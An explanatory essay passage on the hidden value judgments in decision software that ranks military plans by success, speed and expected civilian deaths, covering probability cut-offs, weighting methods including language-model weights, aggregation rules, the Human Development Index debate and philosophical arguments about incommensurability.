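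Language models now make some of these choices. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models to write risk-prediction code for child welfare, health care and employment. The code was meant to predict a person's risk without intervention, but the records included people who looked safer than they were because an intervention had already helped them. Without guidance, the five newest models handled this correctly in 23 percent of child-welfare responses and 2 percent of health-care responses. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, success across the study reached 99 to 100 percent. A military model could make the same mistake if it learned from past strikes that a district is safe to attack, when few civilians died there only because commanders had evacuated it first.

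Analysts may not notice such choices. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92 percent of expert analysts picked the outcome measure their AI agent was instructed to favor, even though the researchers had assigned those instructions at random.

### How sure the software must be

Even with a good measure, somebody has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to record something as a fact. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this makes value judgments unavoidable in science. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so accepting one means deciding that the remaining chance of error is tolerable, and that depends on how bad the error would be. Concluding that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin should require stronger evidence than concluding that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument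 from inductive risk, which Heather Douglas revived in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000).

The argument applies directly to software that labels people. Suppose a program estimates the probability p that a person is a fighter and labels as fighters all those above some cut-off. Let F be the badness of labeling a civilian as a fighter, and M the badness of missing a fighter. Applying the label does less expected damage than withholding it when (1 − p)F is less than pM, that is, when

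p > F / (F + M)

A cut-off of 0.5 implies that mislabeling a civilian is as bad as missing a fighter. A cut-off of 0.9 implies that it is nine times as bad, and 0.99 that it is 99 times as bad. An engineer who leaves the cut-off at 0.5 because it is the default has judged the two errors equally bad, probably without meaning to.

The cut-off can matter more than any weight in the composite score. Suppose Plan A's eight expected noncombatant deaths come from an attack that would kill 20 people, each with a 0.6 probability of being a fighter. With a cut-off of 0.5, the program labels all 20 as fighters and reports no noncombatant deaths. Plan A is then at least as good as its rivals on every measure, so no set of weights could put another plan ahead of it. With a cut-off of 0.75, the program labels none of them as fighters and reports 20 noncombatant deaths.

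Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let the people who act on them decide how certain they need to be. Jeffrey pointed out that the same finding may inform many decisions with different stakes, so no single cut-off could suit them all. A vaccine maker might want more certainty that a batch is free of live virus if children will receive it than if animals will.

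This is good advice for software design. A program that keeps the probabilities can multiply 20 by 0.4 and report eight expected noncombatant deaths without labeling anyone a combatant or noncombatant. The commander still has to decide whether to attack, but an engineer no longer makes part of that decision in advance by setting a cut-off.

Rudner had anticipated the reply, and argued that settling on a probability of 0.6 means accepting the hypothesis that the evidence supports that figure. Jeffrey did not think that having a degree of belief amounts to accepting anything. Douglas's version of the argument is harder to answer, because it concerns judgments that researchers make before they have a probability to report. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists who examined the same liver slides disagreed about which ones showed tumors. Someone had to classify each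 borderline slide, and the consequences of error bear on which classification to choose.

People who label training images for a targeting program face the same choice when a blurred object might be a rifle or a shovel. If their instructions are to mark doubtful cases as fighters, the program will learn to overestimate the chance that someone is a fighter. A reported 0.6 might then correspond to a true chance of 0.4, and Plan A's expected noncombatant deaths would be 12 instead of 8. Jeffrey's advice removes the cut-off from the last step, but a commander who receives only probabilities cannot tell how the labelers handled doubtful cases.

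### What a count of noncombatant deaths leaves out

The measure "expected noncombatant deaths" gives no weight to physical or psychological injury, displacement, lost livelihoods, the loss of a hospital or damage to farmland. It is narrower than the rule of proportionality, which covers injury to civilians and damage to civilian objects as well as deaths.

The count can also miss deaths. Military models for estimating civilian harm often omit secondary explosions and the later effects of destroying services. If Plan B wrecks the water plant, some people may die of disease weeks after the operation ends, and whether they are counted depends on how long a period the analyst chose to cover. With the weights at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 and the original scale of 0 to 8 deaths, each death lowers a plan's score by 0.05 points, so two later deaths would erase Plan B's lead over Plan A.

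Including more kinds of harm in the score means deciding how they compare, such as how many amputations are as bad as one death. Many people find such comparisons repellent, and forecasts of displacement or disease may be too poor to justify a number. A staff could reasonably score deaths alone and describe the other expected harms in words beside the score. But if the software sorts plans by score, those other harms will not affect the order.

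The count also depends on who qualifies as a noncombatant. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the US government counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved otherwise after their deaths. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied in 2016 that it treated all such men as combatants. Under the rule the newspaper described, a strike that killed 20 unidentified men of military age would add nothing to the harm measure. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions instead requires its parties to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it sets no probability threshold for doubt.

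Analysts must also decide whether to count people nobody has seen. They can estimate how many people are inside a building from typical population densities at that hour, or they can count only those a drone has observed. Under the second method, a neighborhood with little surveillance will have few expected deaths, so software that ranks plans by that number will favor attacks in the places the staff know least about.

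## Where the weights come from

A staff that scores plans can get its weights by asking people, calculating them from data or, more recently, asking a language model. Different methods may give the same commander quite different weights, so choosing the method partly determines the result.

### Asking for weights directly

In direct rating, the commander rates each criterion's importance, say from 1 to 10, and the analyst divides each rating by the total. Ratings of 8 for success, 8 for speed and 4 for avoiding harm produce the original weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The values are the commander's own, but the analyst doesn't ask about hours or deaths, so the commander sets an exchange rate between them without seeing it.

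A panel can do something similar by sharing out a fixed number of points. *Step 5*, a set of European Commission training slides by Kovacic, describes a poverty index for which 42 experts from ten countries did this. Experts from India mostly agreed with those from the rest of the world, but experts from China had very different views on ten components. Kovacic advises caution about averaging such answers. For an index of cultural cities, three groups of experts gave its three parts average weights of about 43, 35 and 22. The final weights were 40, 40 and 20, which one of the groups had proposed.

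Swing weighting takes the range of each criterion into account. The commander imagines a plan with the worst value on every criterion, which here means a 70 percent chance of success, 30 hours and eight deaths, and then picks the one criterion they would most want to improve to its best value. If they pick deaths, the improvement from eight to none, called a swing, gets 100 points, and the commander rates the other swings against it.

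| Swing | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from 8 to 0 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Chance of success from 70 to 90 percent | 60 | 0.30 |
| Completion time from 30 hours to 6 | 40 | 0.20 |

Plan B now scores 0.70, and Plans A and C score 0.50 each. The commander can check the points by restating them as a trade-off between time and lives. Forty points for speed means that finishing 24 hours sooner is worth 40 percent as much as sparing eight lives. That is equivalent to sparing 3.2 lives, so one death counts as much as 7.5 hours of delay.

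These weights hold only for these ranges. Adding Plan D, with its 40 deaths, would make the swing on harm five times as large. A consistent commander would then keep harm at 100 points and cut success to 12 and speed to 8. A death would still count as much as 7.5 hours, and Plan B would beat Plan A by 0.90 to 0.83. If the commander reused the old points instead, a death would count as much as only 1.5 hours, and Plan A would win by 0.90 to 0.80. Plan B stays ahead only if the weight on harm, relative to the other two criteria, rises to at least 2.3 times its old value.

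### How people answer

Experiments suggest that people adjust their weights too little when an attribute's range changes. In one experiment from *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, people weighed starting salary against vacation days when judging jobs. According to Baron's *Measuring value tradeoffs* (2000), salaries ran from $25,000 to $35,000, while vacations ran from 10 to 20 days in one version and from 5 to 25 in another. Doubling the range of vacation days should have doubled their weight relative to salary.

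*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects the results of such experiments on an index where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. In the study with the job question, direct rating scored 0.12 and swing weighting 0.62. Trade-off questions, in which people change one value until two differences matter equally to them, scored 0.63 to 0.78. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) tested two other procedures and found too little adjustment with both. Monat lists their index values as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Swing weighting therefore improves greatly on direct rating, but a commander who used it might still undercorrect for Plan D.

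One explanation is that people answer with their own range in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had college students weight criteria for choosing apartments and natural gas plant sites. The weights hardly responded to the ranges, apparently because the students saw no reason to drop the plausible ranges they already had in mind. Monat concludes that analysts should stop asking people to adjust their weights to the ranges and instead combine ordinary importance ratings with a fixed scale whose ends the person chooses. This works only if those ends match what the person was imagining when giving the rating. For example, an officer who rates avoiding harm at 8 out of 10 might be picturing five deaths or five hundred.

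The weights people give also depend on the direction of the question. Baron asked 53 people about buying a CD player. Asked how much more they would pay to shorten a 90-minute trip to 30 minutes, they valued an hour at about $16. Asked how long they would travel to get the price down from $110 to $90, they valued an hour at about $40. For a television at three times the price, both figures nearly doubled. A commander might likewise trade time against lives at one rate when asked how long to wait to spare a life, and at another when asked how many lives to risk to save a day.

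Under equal weights, splitting speed into a start time and a finish time automatically raised its share from a third to a half. People who are free to choose any weights also tend to give a goal more weight in total when an analyst splits it into parts, as Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt found in a 1988 experiment. A commander who would give speed 0.20 might give the two times 0.15 each, because each seems too important for less. Setting the weight for speed as a whole before dividing it would prevent this.

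Baron's remedy for inconsistent answers is to show people the conflict and ask them to resolve it. In health studies by Baron and colleagues, published in 1999, participants did not seriously object to this, and different methods then gave more consistent results. For the three plans, an analyst could ask the commander about both hours per life and lives per hour, then let the commander settle on a single rate.

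### The analytic hierarchy process

In the mathematician Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, an analyst asks a decision-maker which of two criteria is more important, and by how much on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose a commander says that avoiding harm is 3 times as important as success and 7 times as important as speed, and that success is 5 times as important as speed. The analyst enters these ratios in a table.

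| | Success | Avoiding harm | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 1/3 | 5 |
| Avoiding harm | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Speed | 1/5 | 1/7 | 1 |

Kovacic works through a table of comparisons. Dividing each entry by its column total and averaging across each row gives weights of 0.28, 0.64 and 0.07. Saaty's own calculation uses the table's principal eigenvector, which gives almost the same result.

The answers are slightly inconsistent. If harm is 3 times as important as success, and success is 5 times as important as speed, then harm should be 15 times as important as speed. A consistency ratio compares such discrepancies with those in random answers. Analysts usually accept a ratio below 0.1, and this table's is about 0.06. But with the weights above, a death counts as 26 hours of delay, and if harm were weighted 15 times as heavily as speed, it would count as 45. The commander couldn't have answered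 15, because the scale stops at 9. The comparisons also leave out the ranges, so the commander never sees the 26 hours or the 45.

The test catches many poor answers. In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) trained pairs of law students to apply the method to legal questions, then discarded 12 of the 20 resulting sets of judgments as invalid or inconsistent. The method also requires many questions. According to *Comparison of weighting methods used in multicriteria decision analysis frameworks in healthcare*, n criteria require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so 12 criteria would take 66, compared with 12 questions for direct rating.

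The longest dispute about the method concerns rank reversal, in which adding an option changes the order of the existing ones. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published a well-known example in 1983. On three equally weighted criteria, one option beat another by 0.47 to 0.45. When they added a copy of the winner, the former loser came first, by 0.37 to 0.29. In its original form, the method divides each option's rating on a criterion by the sum of all the options' ratings, so the copy lowered scores most on the criteria where the original winner was strong.

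Saaty and other defenders replied that such reversals can be reasonable because people sometimes value a thing less when it is common, as when a shopper loses interest in a hat after seeing a whole shelf of them. This argument suits goods that people value for being rare, but not military plans, since a second copy of Plan B in the folder has no bearing on whether Plan B is better than Plan A. The defenders also offered an "ideal" version that divides by the best option's rating instead of the sum, so adding a copy changes nothing. A weighted sum on a local scale can also reverse rankings, as Plan D showed, but adding a copy cannot cause this because the best and worst values stay the same.

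### Weights from rankings and choices

Many people find it easier to put criteria in order than to give numbers. Surrogate weights turn the order into numbers by formula. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, surveys five decades of such formulas. Rank sum gives three criteria 3, 2 and 1 points, and rank reciprocal gives them 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The rank order centroid is the average of all the sets of weights that fit the order, which for the criterion ranked i out of n comes to

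wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

The table applies these formulas to a commander who ranks the swing on harm first, success second and speed third.

| Formula | Avoiding harm | Success | Speed | Price of one death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank sum | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 9 hours |
| Rank reciprocal | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 9 hours |
| Rank order centroid | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 16.5 hours |

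The commander ranks the criteria, but the formula sets how many hours count as much as one death. In the Simos method, people can also place blank cards between criteria to show larger gaps in importance, which gives them some control over that tradeoff.

Choice experiments infer weights instead of asking people for them. People choose repeatedly between two hypothetical plans, and a statistical model finds the weights that best explain their choices. In a common version, each death or hour lowers the log-odds of choosing a plan by a fixed amount. If a death lowers them by 0.6 and an hour by 0.1, a death counts as much as 6 hours. The healthcare comparison rates the risk of bias as low for this method and high for direct rating, though these ratings are its authors' judgments. It also reports a criticism that choice experiments become less valuable as the stakes rise, which would be a serious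 drawback in war.

Most choice experiments need hundreds of participants and produce one set of weights for the whole sample. Officers, taxpayers and people who live near the target would presumably choose differently, so whoever recruits the sample strongly influences the weights.

### Equal weights

Designers who don't want to choose weights often make them all equal, which Kovacic calls the most common scheme in composite indicators. The psychologist Robyn Dawes defended this approach in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), showing that equally weighted sums often predict outcomes, such as students' grades, better than expert judges do and about as well as sums with weights fitted to data.

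This works because each measure points in a known direction, and the measures usually rise and fall together. Different weights then give similar rankings, while fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the data. Above all, the formulas predict the students' eventual grades, so anyone can check which formula came closest.

The three plans have no such outcome. After the operation, the staff can learn how long it took and how many people died, but not how many hours of delay each death should have counted for. The criteria also conflict, so the weights affect the order of the plans. With equal weights, a death counts as 3 hours of delay because the plans differ by 24 hours and eight deaths. Equal weights do rather badly at matching a person's own preferences. In the simulations that Danielson reviews, the rank order centroid formula picks the same option as the person's true weights more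 often than equal weights do.

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robots respect restrictions, recover safely from failures, cope with software upgrades and remain accountable to people. Each of these four parts has a weight of 0.25 in the overall score, which the paper calls a "neutral default that does not privilege any dimension a priori". But three measures share the weight for restrictions and six share the weight for accountability, so each restriction measure counts twice as much as each accountability measure. Weighting all 18 measures equally would be just as neutral, but it would raise the weight for accountability to 0.33 and cut the weight for restrictions to 0.17.

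The four systems they tested still rank in the same order under three sets of weights, and would do so with 18 equally weighted measures too. The top system leads clearly on three parts of the score and roughly ties on the fourth, so almost any weights would put it first. However, it completed only 70 percent of its tasks, compared with 88 to 90 percent for the others, and task success has no weight in the score. If task success were included, the top system would trail on that part, and the ranking could then depend on the weights.

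A comparison with equal weights can also make a ranking look more robust than it is. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scores 37 language models as substitutes for survey respondents. Equal weights give nearly the same ranking as the default weights (rank correlation 0.99). But the defaults were already fairly close to equal, ranging only from 0.10 to 0.25 across five components. With another set of weights, the correlation falls to 0.50.

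### Weights from data

Statistical methods are meant to set weights without relying on anyone's opinion. The best known, principal component analysis, finds the combination of measures that varies most across the options. It gives large weights to measures that correlate with each other and a small weight to a measure that doesn't correlate with the rest. Kovacic shows that in the European Skills Index, the method would give weights of 0.40 to developing skills and 0.38 to getting people into work, but only 0.23 to matching skills with jobs, which correlates poorly with the other two. The index's own adjusted weights instead give the most to matching, at 0.40, and 0.30 to each of the others.

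For the three plans, the method gives weights of about 0.57 to success, 0.59 to speed and −0.57 to avoiding harm. A plan would gain points for killing more people, because the plans that are fast and likely to succeed are also the deadly ones. Reversing all three signs would fit the data equally well but would penalize success and speed. No analyst would accept either set of weights, even though the calculation is correct, because it describes only how the measures vary together and not which of them people want.

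Weights fitted to past decisions contain value judgments. An analyst collects plans that commanders approved or rejected, then finds the weights that best reproduce those decisions. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), which scores AI-written financial work, describes five ways to set weights. The one it calls "most rigorous" similarly fits weights to reviewers' decisions to accept or reject the work. Its headline scores use equal weights instead, on the grounds that no plausible weights would reverse the main result.

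Fitting is a rigorous way to describe what people did. If past commanders accepted one more death to save an hour, the fitted weights will reproduce that trade, whether the commanders believed in it, were under pressure or had poor forecasts. A fitted formula is more consistent than the people it imitates, because fatigue and distraction don't affect it, but it applies their shared biases just as consistently. It could be more useful for showing commanders the trades they have been making. A commander who learns that last year's approvals implied a trade of one death per hour saved may decide to change that rate.

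### Weights from language models

Asking a language model for weights is quick, cheap and increasingly common. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) cites six recent papers in which a model weights the criteria for grading other models' answers, and proposes having the model compare the criteria in pairs instead. *CritLens* (2026), a tool for choosing products based on reviews, has a model fill in an analytic hierarchy table to set the starting weights.

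How closely language models' weights agree with experts' weights varies widely. In *Large language models as virtual experts?*, Memduhoğlu, Fulman and colleagues (2026) compared six models with ten experts on 14 criteria for siting solar plants. The best model and prompt produced weights that had a correlation of 0.84 with the experts' consensus, close to the usual agreement between experts. But the models tended to underrate terrain and overrate connections to infrastructure.

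*Retrieval over Response* (2026) found that when five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, directly rated 16 factors in wildfire risk, their average correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.01. Debate among the models raised the correlation to 0.18, and prompts built around indicators from published studies raised it to 0.60. Those prompts also supplied weights from the studies, so some of the agreement probably comes from the models repeating what experts had already written.

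The same model can also weight criteria differently under different conditions. *LLMs-based weighting for MCDM* (2026) found that ChatGPT's weights for six logistics criteria changed with the prompt. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), GPT-4o and a Claude 3.5 model chose which patient should receive a transplant. They put drinking habits ahead of age when they had access to their earlier answers, and reversed that order when they did not.

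The most detailed audit is by Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*. They had a small model play three staff roles at a clinic and rate the importance of patients' waiting time, idle time and overtime. At first, each role gave its own main concern more weight than the other roles did, in all 12 comparisons. After three rounds of exchanging scores, this was still clearly true in three comparisons and had reversed in six. Averaging the scores mechanically kept all 12 differences, so a staff that wants its weights to reflect several viewpoints would do better to average the scores than to have the models exchange them.

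Boresta and colleagues then ran a choice experiment with two larger models, which picked between ways of running an emergency department. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model with no bias toward either position would pick the first option half the time. The larger of the two picked the first option in 69 to 82 percent of cases, depending on its role. The smaller one picked the same option in both orders for only 19 to 26 percent of pairs, and in 6 of 30 checks it chose an option that was worse on both measures.

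These were modest models that can run on local computers, and stronger ones may well give steadier answers. Even then, it would be unclear whose values the weights express, because the weights depend on the training text, the developers' choices and the prompt. Asking another model cannot settle this. *Retrieval Augmented Decision-Making* (2025) checked its machine-made weights by showing a language model both those weights and a version the researchers had altered, then asking which suited the decision better. If the model preferred the originals, that might only be because the two systems learned from similar text.

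*CritLens* leaves the final say to a person, who reviews the model's weights. That review will be more useful if the software first converts the weights into exchange rates between criteria.

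## Adding up versus setting limits

Wherever the weights come from, a weighted sum lets a good result on one criterion make up for a bad result on another. Decision analysts call this compensation, and a weighted sum sets no limit on it. At the original rate of 1.5 hours per death, a plan that finished a 30-day operation in one day could kill 464 more noncombatants than the slower plan and still tie with it. At 6 hours per death, it could kill 116 more. Raising the weight on harm lowers this number but never brings it to zero. *Beyond GDP* (Munda, 2012) gives civilian examples from a sustainability index built as a weighted sum, where economic growth can always make up for environmental destruction and clean air can make up for a loss of drinking water.

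Designers who object to this can keep the weights and change the aggregation rule. The table shows the results of applying five rules to the three plans. All five use the same forecasts, and those that use weights keep the original 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

| Rule | Plan that comes first |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A |
| Weighted product | B |
| Limit of five expected deaths, then a weighted sum | B |
| Least harm first, then success, then speed | C |
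| Outranking, with a veto on five or more extra deaths | A or B |

Any of the three plans can come first, so whoever picks the rule may have more influence than whoever picks the weights.

### Weighted products

A weighted product raises each scaled criterion to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. For Plan B this gives

0.75^0.4 × 0.50^0.4 × 0.75^0.2 = 0.64

Plans A and C both score 0, because each is the worst of the three on at least one measure, and one zero makes the whole product zero. The deadliest plan, Plan A, therefore gets the same score as Plan C, which kills nobody but is the slowest. The result also depends heavily on where the analyst ends the harm scale. If it ended at nine deaths instead of eight, Plan A's total would rise from 0 to 0.644, just ahead of Plan B's 0.642.

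When no score is zero, multiplying scores still lets a good score make up for a bad one, but the trade-off between deaths and delay varies from plan to plan. With these weights and scales, a death counts as much as 1.5 × (scaled speed / scaled harm) hours of delay. That is one hour for Plan B and six hours for an equally fast plan that kills seven people. Each death therefore counts for more as the toll rises, which many people would welcome. But each death also counts for less as a plan gets slower. If a plan kills two people and takes 29 hours, a death counts as much as only five minutes of delay, and it is hard to see why a victim should matter less because the operation is slow.

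### Limits and priority orders

With a hard limit, the software first discards every plan that crosses the limit, then scores the rest. If the limit is five expected deaths, the software discards Plan A regardless of the weights, and Plan B outscores Plan C by 0.65 to 0.20. The software should score the remaining plans on the original scales, because rescaling to Plans B and C alone would double the number of hours treated as equivalent to one death, from 1.5 to 3.

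Below the limit, saving time can still offset expected deaths in the score. If one death is weighted the same as 1.5 hours, a plan with five expected deaths scores higher than an otherwise identical plan with none if it finishes more than 7.5 hours sooner. A commander who sets a limit therefore still needs to choose the weight for harm carefully.

A strict priority order uses no weights. Plans are compared on the most important criterion, and the next one is used only to break a tie. If harm comes first, Plan C wins. But people who say "safety first" rarely want anything this extreme. A plan with 0.01 fewer expected deaths would beat another even if its chance of success were 10 percent and the other's were 90. Because forecasts almost never tie exactly, success and speed would hardly ever count.

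The obvious fix, treating plans as tied on harm when they are within one expected death of each other, can make the ranking circular. Suppose three plans have 0, 0.8 and 1.6 expected deaths, and chances of success of 70, 80 and 90 percent. The second plan beats the first and the third beats the second, both on success, but the first beats the third on deaths.

### Outranking and vetoes

Roy's ELECTRE methods compare plans in pairs. To test whether one plan outranks another, the analyst adds up the weights of the criteria on which the first does at least as well as the second. The first outranks the second if the total reaches a threshold, say 0.7, and no veto applies. A veto applies if the first is worse on some criterion by a set amount, say five deaths.

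Plan A does better than Plan B on criteria with a combined weight of 0.8, which is enough to outrank it, but the veto applies because Plan A has six more expected deaths. Plan B does better than Plan A only on harm, which has a weight of 0.2, so neither plan outranks the other. The same is true of A and C. Plan B outranks Plan C because it does better on criteria with a combined weight of 0.8 and has only two more expected deaths, too few to trigger the veto. The commander learns that Plan C is beaten and that the choice between A and B needs judgment.

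This kind of veto depends on the difference in deaths between two plans, not on how many people each would kill. If the only options would kill 100 and 103 people, it doesn't apply. A staff that wants to rule out both plans also needs a hard limit on deaths.

Without a veto, outranking can protect people less than a sum does because, like Condorcet's rule, it ignores the size of differences. Sums and pairwise methods can also produce considerably different rankings in practice. Munda describes the 2005 Environmental Sustainability Index, which ranked 146 countries by a sum of 21 equally weighted indicators. When its developers tried a pairwise method, 43 countries moved by more than ten places. Spain rose from 76th to 45th, and Indonesia, which did very badly on some indicators, fell from 75th to 114th. None of the top 30 moved that far, probably because they did fairly well on most indicators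 and had little to compensate for.

Pairwise methods also have limits, which Munda traces to a theorem of Kenneth Arrow and Hervé Raynaud. A method that uses only the order of the options on each criterion can respect unanimity whatever the results are, ignore options outside the list, and respond to every increase in support only if it copies the ranking of a single criterion. Every other pairwise method must break at least one of these three conditions. For instance, adding a Plan D may change the order of A and B.

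### The Human Development Index after 2010

The Human Development Index shows how switching from a sum to a product can change the value of life implied by a score. Until 2010, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) took the ordinary average of the index's three scaled components. Since then, it has multiplied them and taken the cube root. It still uses the logarithm of income. UNDP made the change so that good performance on one component could not fully make up for poor performance on another.

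Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, worked out how much extra income per head would make up for losing one year of life expectancy. Under the new formula the answer is

value of a year = Y × ln(Y / Y₀) / (L − L₀)

where Y is income per head, L is life expectancy, and Y₀ and L₀ are the values that score 0. In the 2010 data Zimbabwe had an income of $176 per head, barely above the floor of $163, and a life expectancy of 47, compared with a floor of 20. A year of life there was worth about 50 cents.

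| | Value of a year of life expectancy | As a share of income per head |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | $0.51 | under 0.3% |
| Liberia | $5.51 | 1.7% |
| Richest countries | about $9,000 | about 10% |

The highest value is more than 17,000 times the lowest, although the richest country's income is only 460 times the poorest's. Zimbabwe could have raised its score with a policy that added 52 cents to average income but cut life expectancy by a year.

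The old formula also gave a year a lower dollar value in poor countries, but that value was about 10 percent of income everywhere, as Ghislandi, Sanderson and Scherbov (2018) show in *A Simple Measure of Human Development*. According to Ravallion, the switch to a product lowered the value of a year in all but eight of 169 countries. Yet the two formulas rank countries almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.999, so comparing rankings alone would have suggested that little had changed.

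Rodríguez (2010), writing for the index's own office, defended it in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. Rodríguez argued that the index measures capabilities, or what people are able to do and be, and that extra income adds little to capabilities in rich countries. Rodríguez concluded that it takes a lot of income to make up for a lost year there, and that the dollar figures are not "values" of anything. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodríguez could not dismiss trade-offs as irrelevant while defending a reform whose whole purpose was to change them. Ravallion's argument is stronger, because a government that treats a higher score as progress will act on the index's trade-offs, whatever its designers meant it to measure.

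A deeper disagreement is whether a year of life should count for more in countries where people live better. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, says it should count the same everywhere and recommends going back to the sum. Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, argues that it should count for more, because anyone would rather spend an extra year with Italy's income and schooling than with Zimbabwe's. On this view, an extra year can add less to Zimbabwe's score and still deserve priority, because people can decide separately to put worse-off countries first.

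Fleurbaey's argument works for comparisons between countries, but it doesn't help with the trade-off within Zimbabwe. Giving Zimbabwe priority makes any rise in its score count for more, even when the rise comes from a trade-off that shortens its people's lives by a year.

Much of the trouble comes from the floor of the income scale. Fleurbaey holds that when scores are multiplied, zero should mark a level so catastrophic that nothing else matters. Zimbabwe was very poor, but a longer life was surely still worth a great deal to its people. In *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?*, Ravallion calculates that the country could have matched the next-lowest score, the Democratic Republic of the Congo's, by raising either life expectancy to 154 years or income to $240.

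UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) now set the floor at $100. With Zimbabwe's 2010 figures, that change alone would raise the value of a year of life sevenfold, to about $3.70. Ghislandi and colleagues find much smaller gaps between countries under the 2016 formula, which values a year at 9.3 percent of income in Austria and 6.2 percent in Haiti.

Ravallion preferred a different index, devised by Satya Chakravarty, which also limits compensation. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's approach gives more sensible trade-offs but less sensible rankings. UNDP still uses both rules, multiplying the three main components but taking an ordinary average of the two schooling measures. High enrollment among children can therefore make up for the schooling that adults missed.

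### Whether every harm has a price

No formula can settle whether anyone should trade deaths for speed. Some people hold that no benefit can justify certain harms. The law of war, for example, forbids deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the military advantage, although it lets commanders weigh incidental deaths against that advantage. Threshold deontology, a middle position, forbids a harm unless the stakes are extreme. It might allow killing one innocent person to save a thousand, but not to save five.

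Other people doubt that lives and hours fit on one scale. Joseph Raz offered a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose a commander thinks hard about Plans B and C and cannot call either one better. If they were equal, finishing Plan C an hour sooner would make it better. If the commander still can't say which is better after that change, the plans were not equal. Raz calls such options incommensurable. A pair of scores cannot represent this relation, because one number is always higher than, lower than or equal to another.

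Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), accepts that such options are neither better, worse nor equal, but argues that people can still compare them. Plan C is clearly better than a version of Plan B that kills 2,000 people. Removing one death at a time from that version should never make the two plans incomparable, so Plan C must still be comparable with the real Plan B. Chang calls such options "on a par". Both Raz's view and Chang's imply that a program should be able to report that neither plan is better, which outranking methods can do but weighted sums cannot.

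Munda defends incommensurability with an argument from the philosopher Peter Geach about the word "good". An old car is an old means of transport, but a good car is not necessarily a good means of transport, for example in a historic city center. What counts as good depends on the purpose, so Munda concludes that one scale can serve only one objective. But a commander's score has a single purpose, choosing a plan, and the argument does not show that several criteria can't be combined for that purpose.

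A choice can fit a wide range of exchange rates, as the three plans show. People who favor weighted sums are therefore only partly right when they reply, as they often do, that refusing to set a rate is pointless because every choice implies one. Suppose the commander picks Plan B, and a percentage point of success counts as 1.2 hours, as it does under the original weights. Preferring B to A implies that a death counts for at least 3 hours, and preferring B to C implies that it counts for at most 15. The commander may have had no rate in mind. The choices of someone who always puts harm first imply no finite rate.

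The reply is stronger when it covers many decisions. Suppose a commander waits 20 hours to spare one life on Monday, then refuses to wait 2 hours to spare one on Tuesday. Reversing both decisions would have spared as many lives and saved 18 hours. That should trouble even someone who rejects exchange rates, unless the operations differed in a way the figures leave out.

Absolute limits have their own difficulty with risk. Almost any attack has some chance of killing a noncombatant, so a ban on all such risk would rule out nearly every operation. A pacifist may accept that, but a military staff will look for an acceptable level of risk. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith pointed out in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that several acts can each stay below such a level but together exceed it. For example, three strikes with four expected deaths each would pass a limit of five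 expected deaths, but a single operation combining them would have 12 and fail. A staff could therefore get around the limit by splitting its plans. Applying the limit to a whole month would prevent this, but then whether a strike is allowed would depend on what other units had done that month.

Limits also create an arbitrary jump at the boundary. A plan with 5.0 expected deaths passes and one with 5.1 fails, however much better it is otherwise, even though no forecast of deaths is accurate to a tenth. A penalty per death that rises steeply would avoid the jump, but it is easier to argue with than a limit. A commander under pressure to finish quickly can always decide that speed matters more than usual this time. To get past a limit, the commander has to ask someone else's permission or tamper with the forecast. That is a good practical reason to have limits even if a large enough benefit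 could justify any harm.

### The judgments inside a limit

Setting a limit moves a value judgment from the weights to the limit. With the original weights, Plan A ranks first if the limit is eight or more expected deaths, Plan B ranks first if it is at least two but less than eight, and only Plan C qualifies if it is below two. Because the limit determines which plan is selected, someone who sets it after seeing the plans is in effect choosing among them.

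Someone must also decide who may waive the limit. If the commander can waive it alone, it is little more than a warning. If only a higher headquarters can, as with some casualty cut-offs in targeting, the limit works partly as a time penalty, because a waiver that takes four hours to obtain adds four hours to the plan. The staff must decide what the software should do when every plan crosses the limit. It could show the least harmful plan, which turns the limit into a priority order, or recommend not attacking, which ought to be an option anyway.

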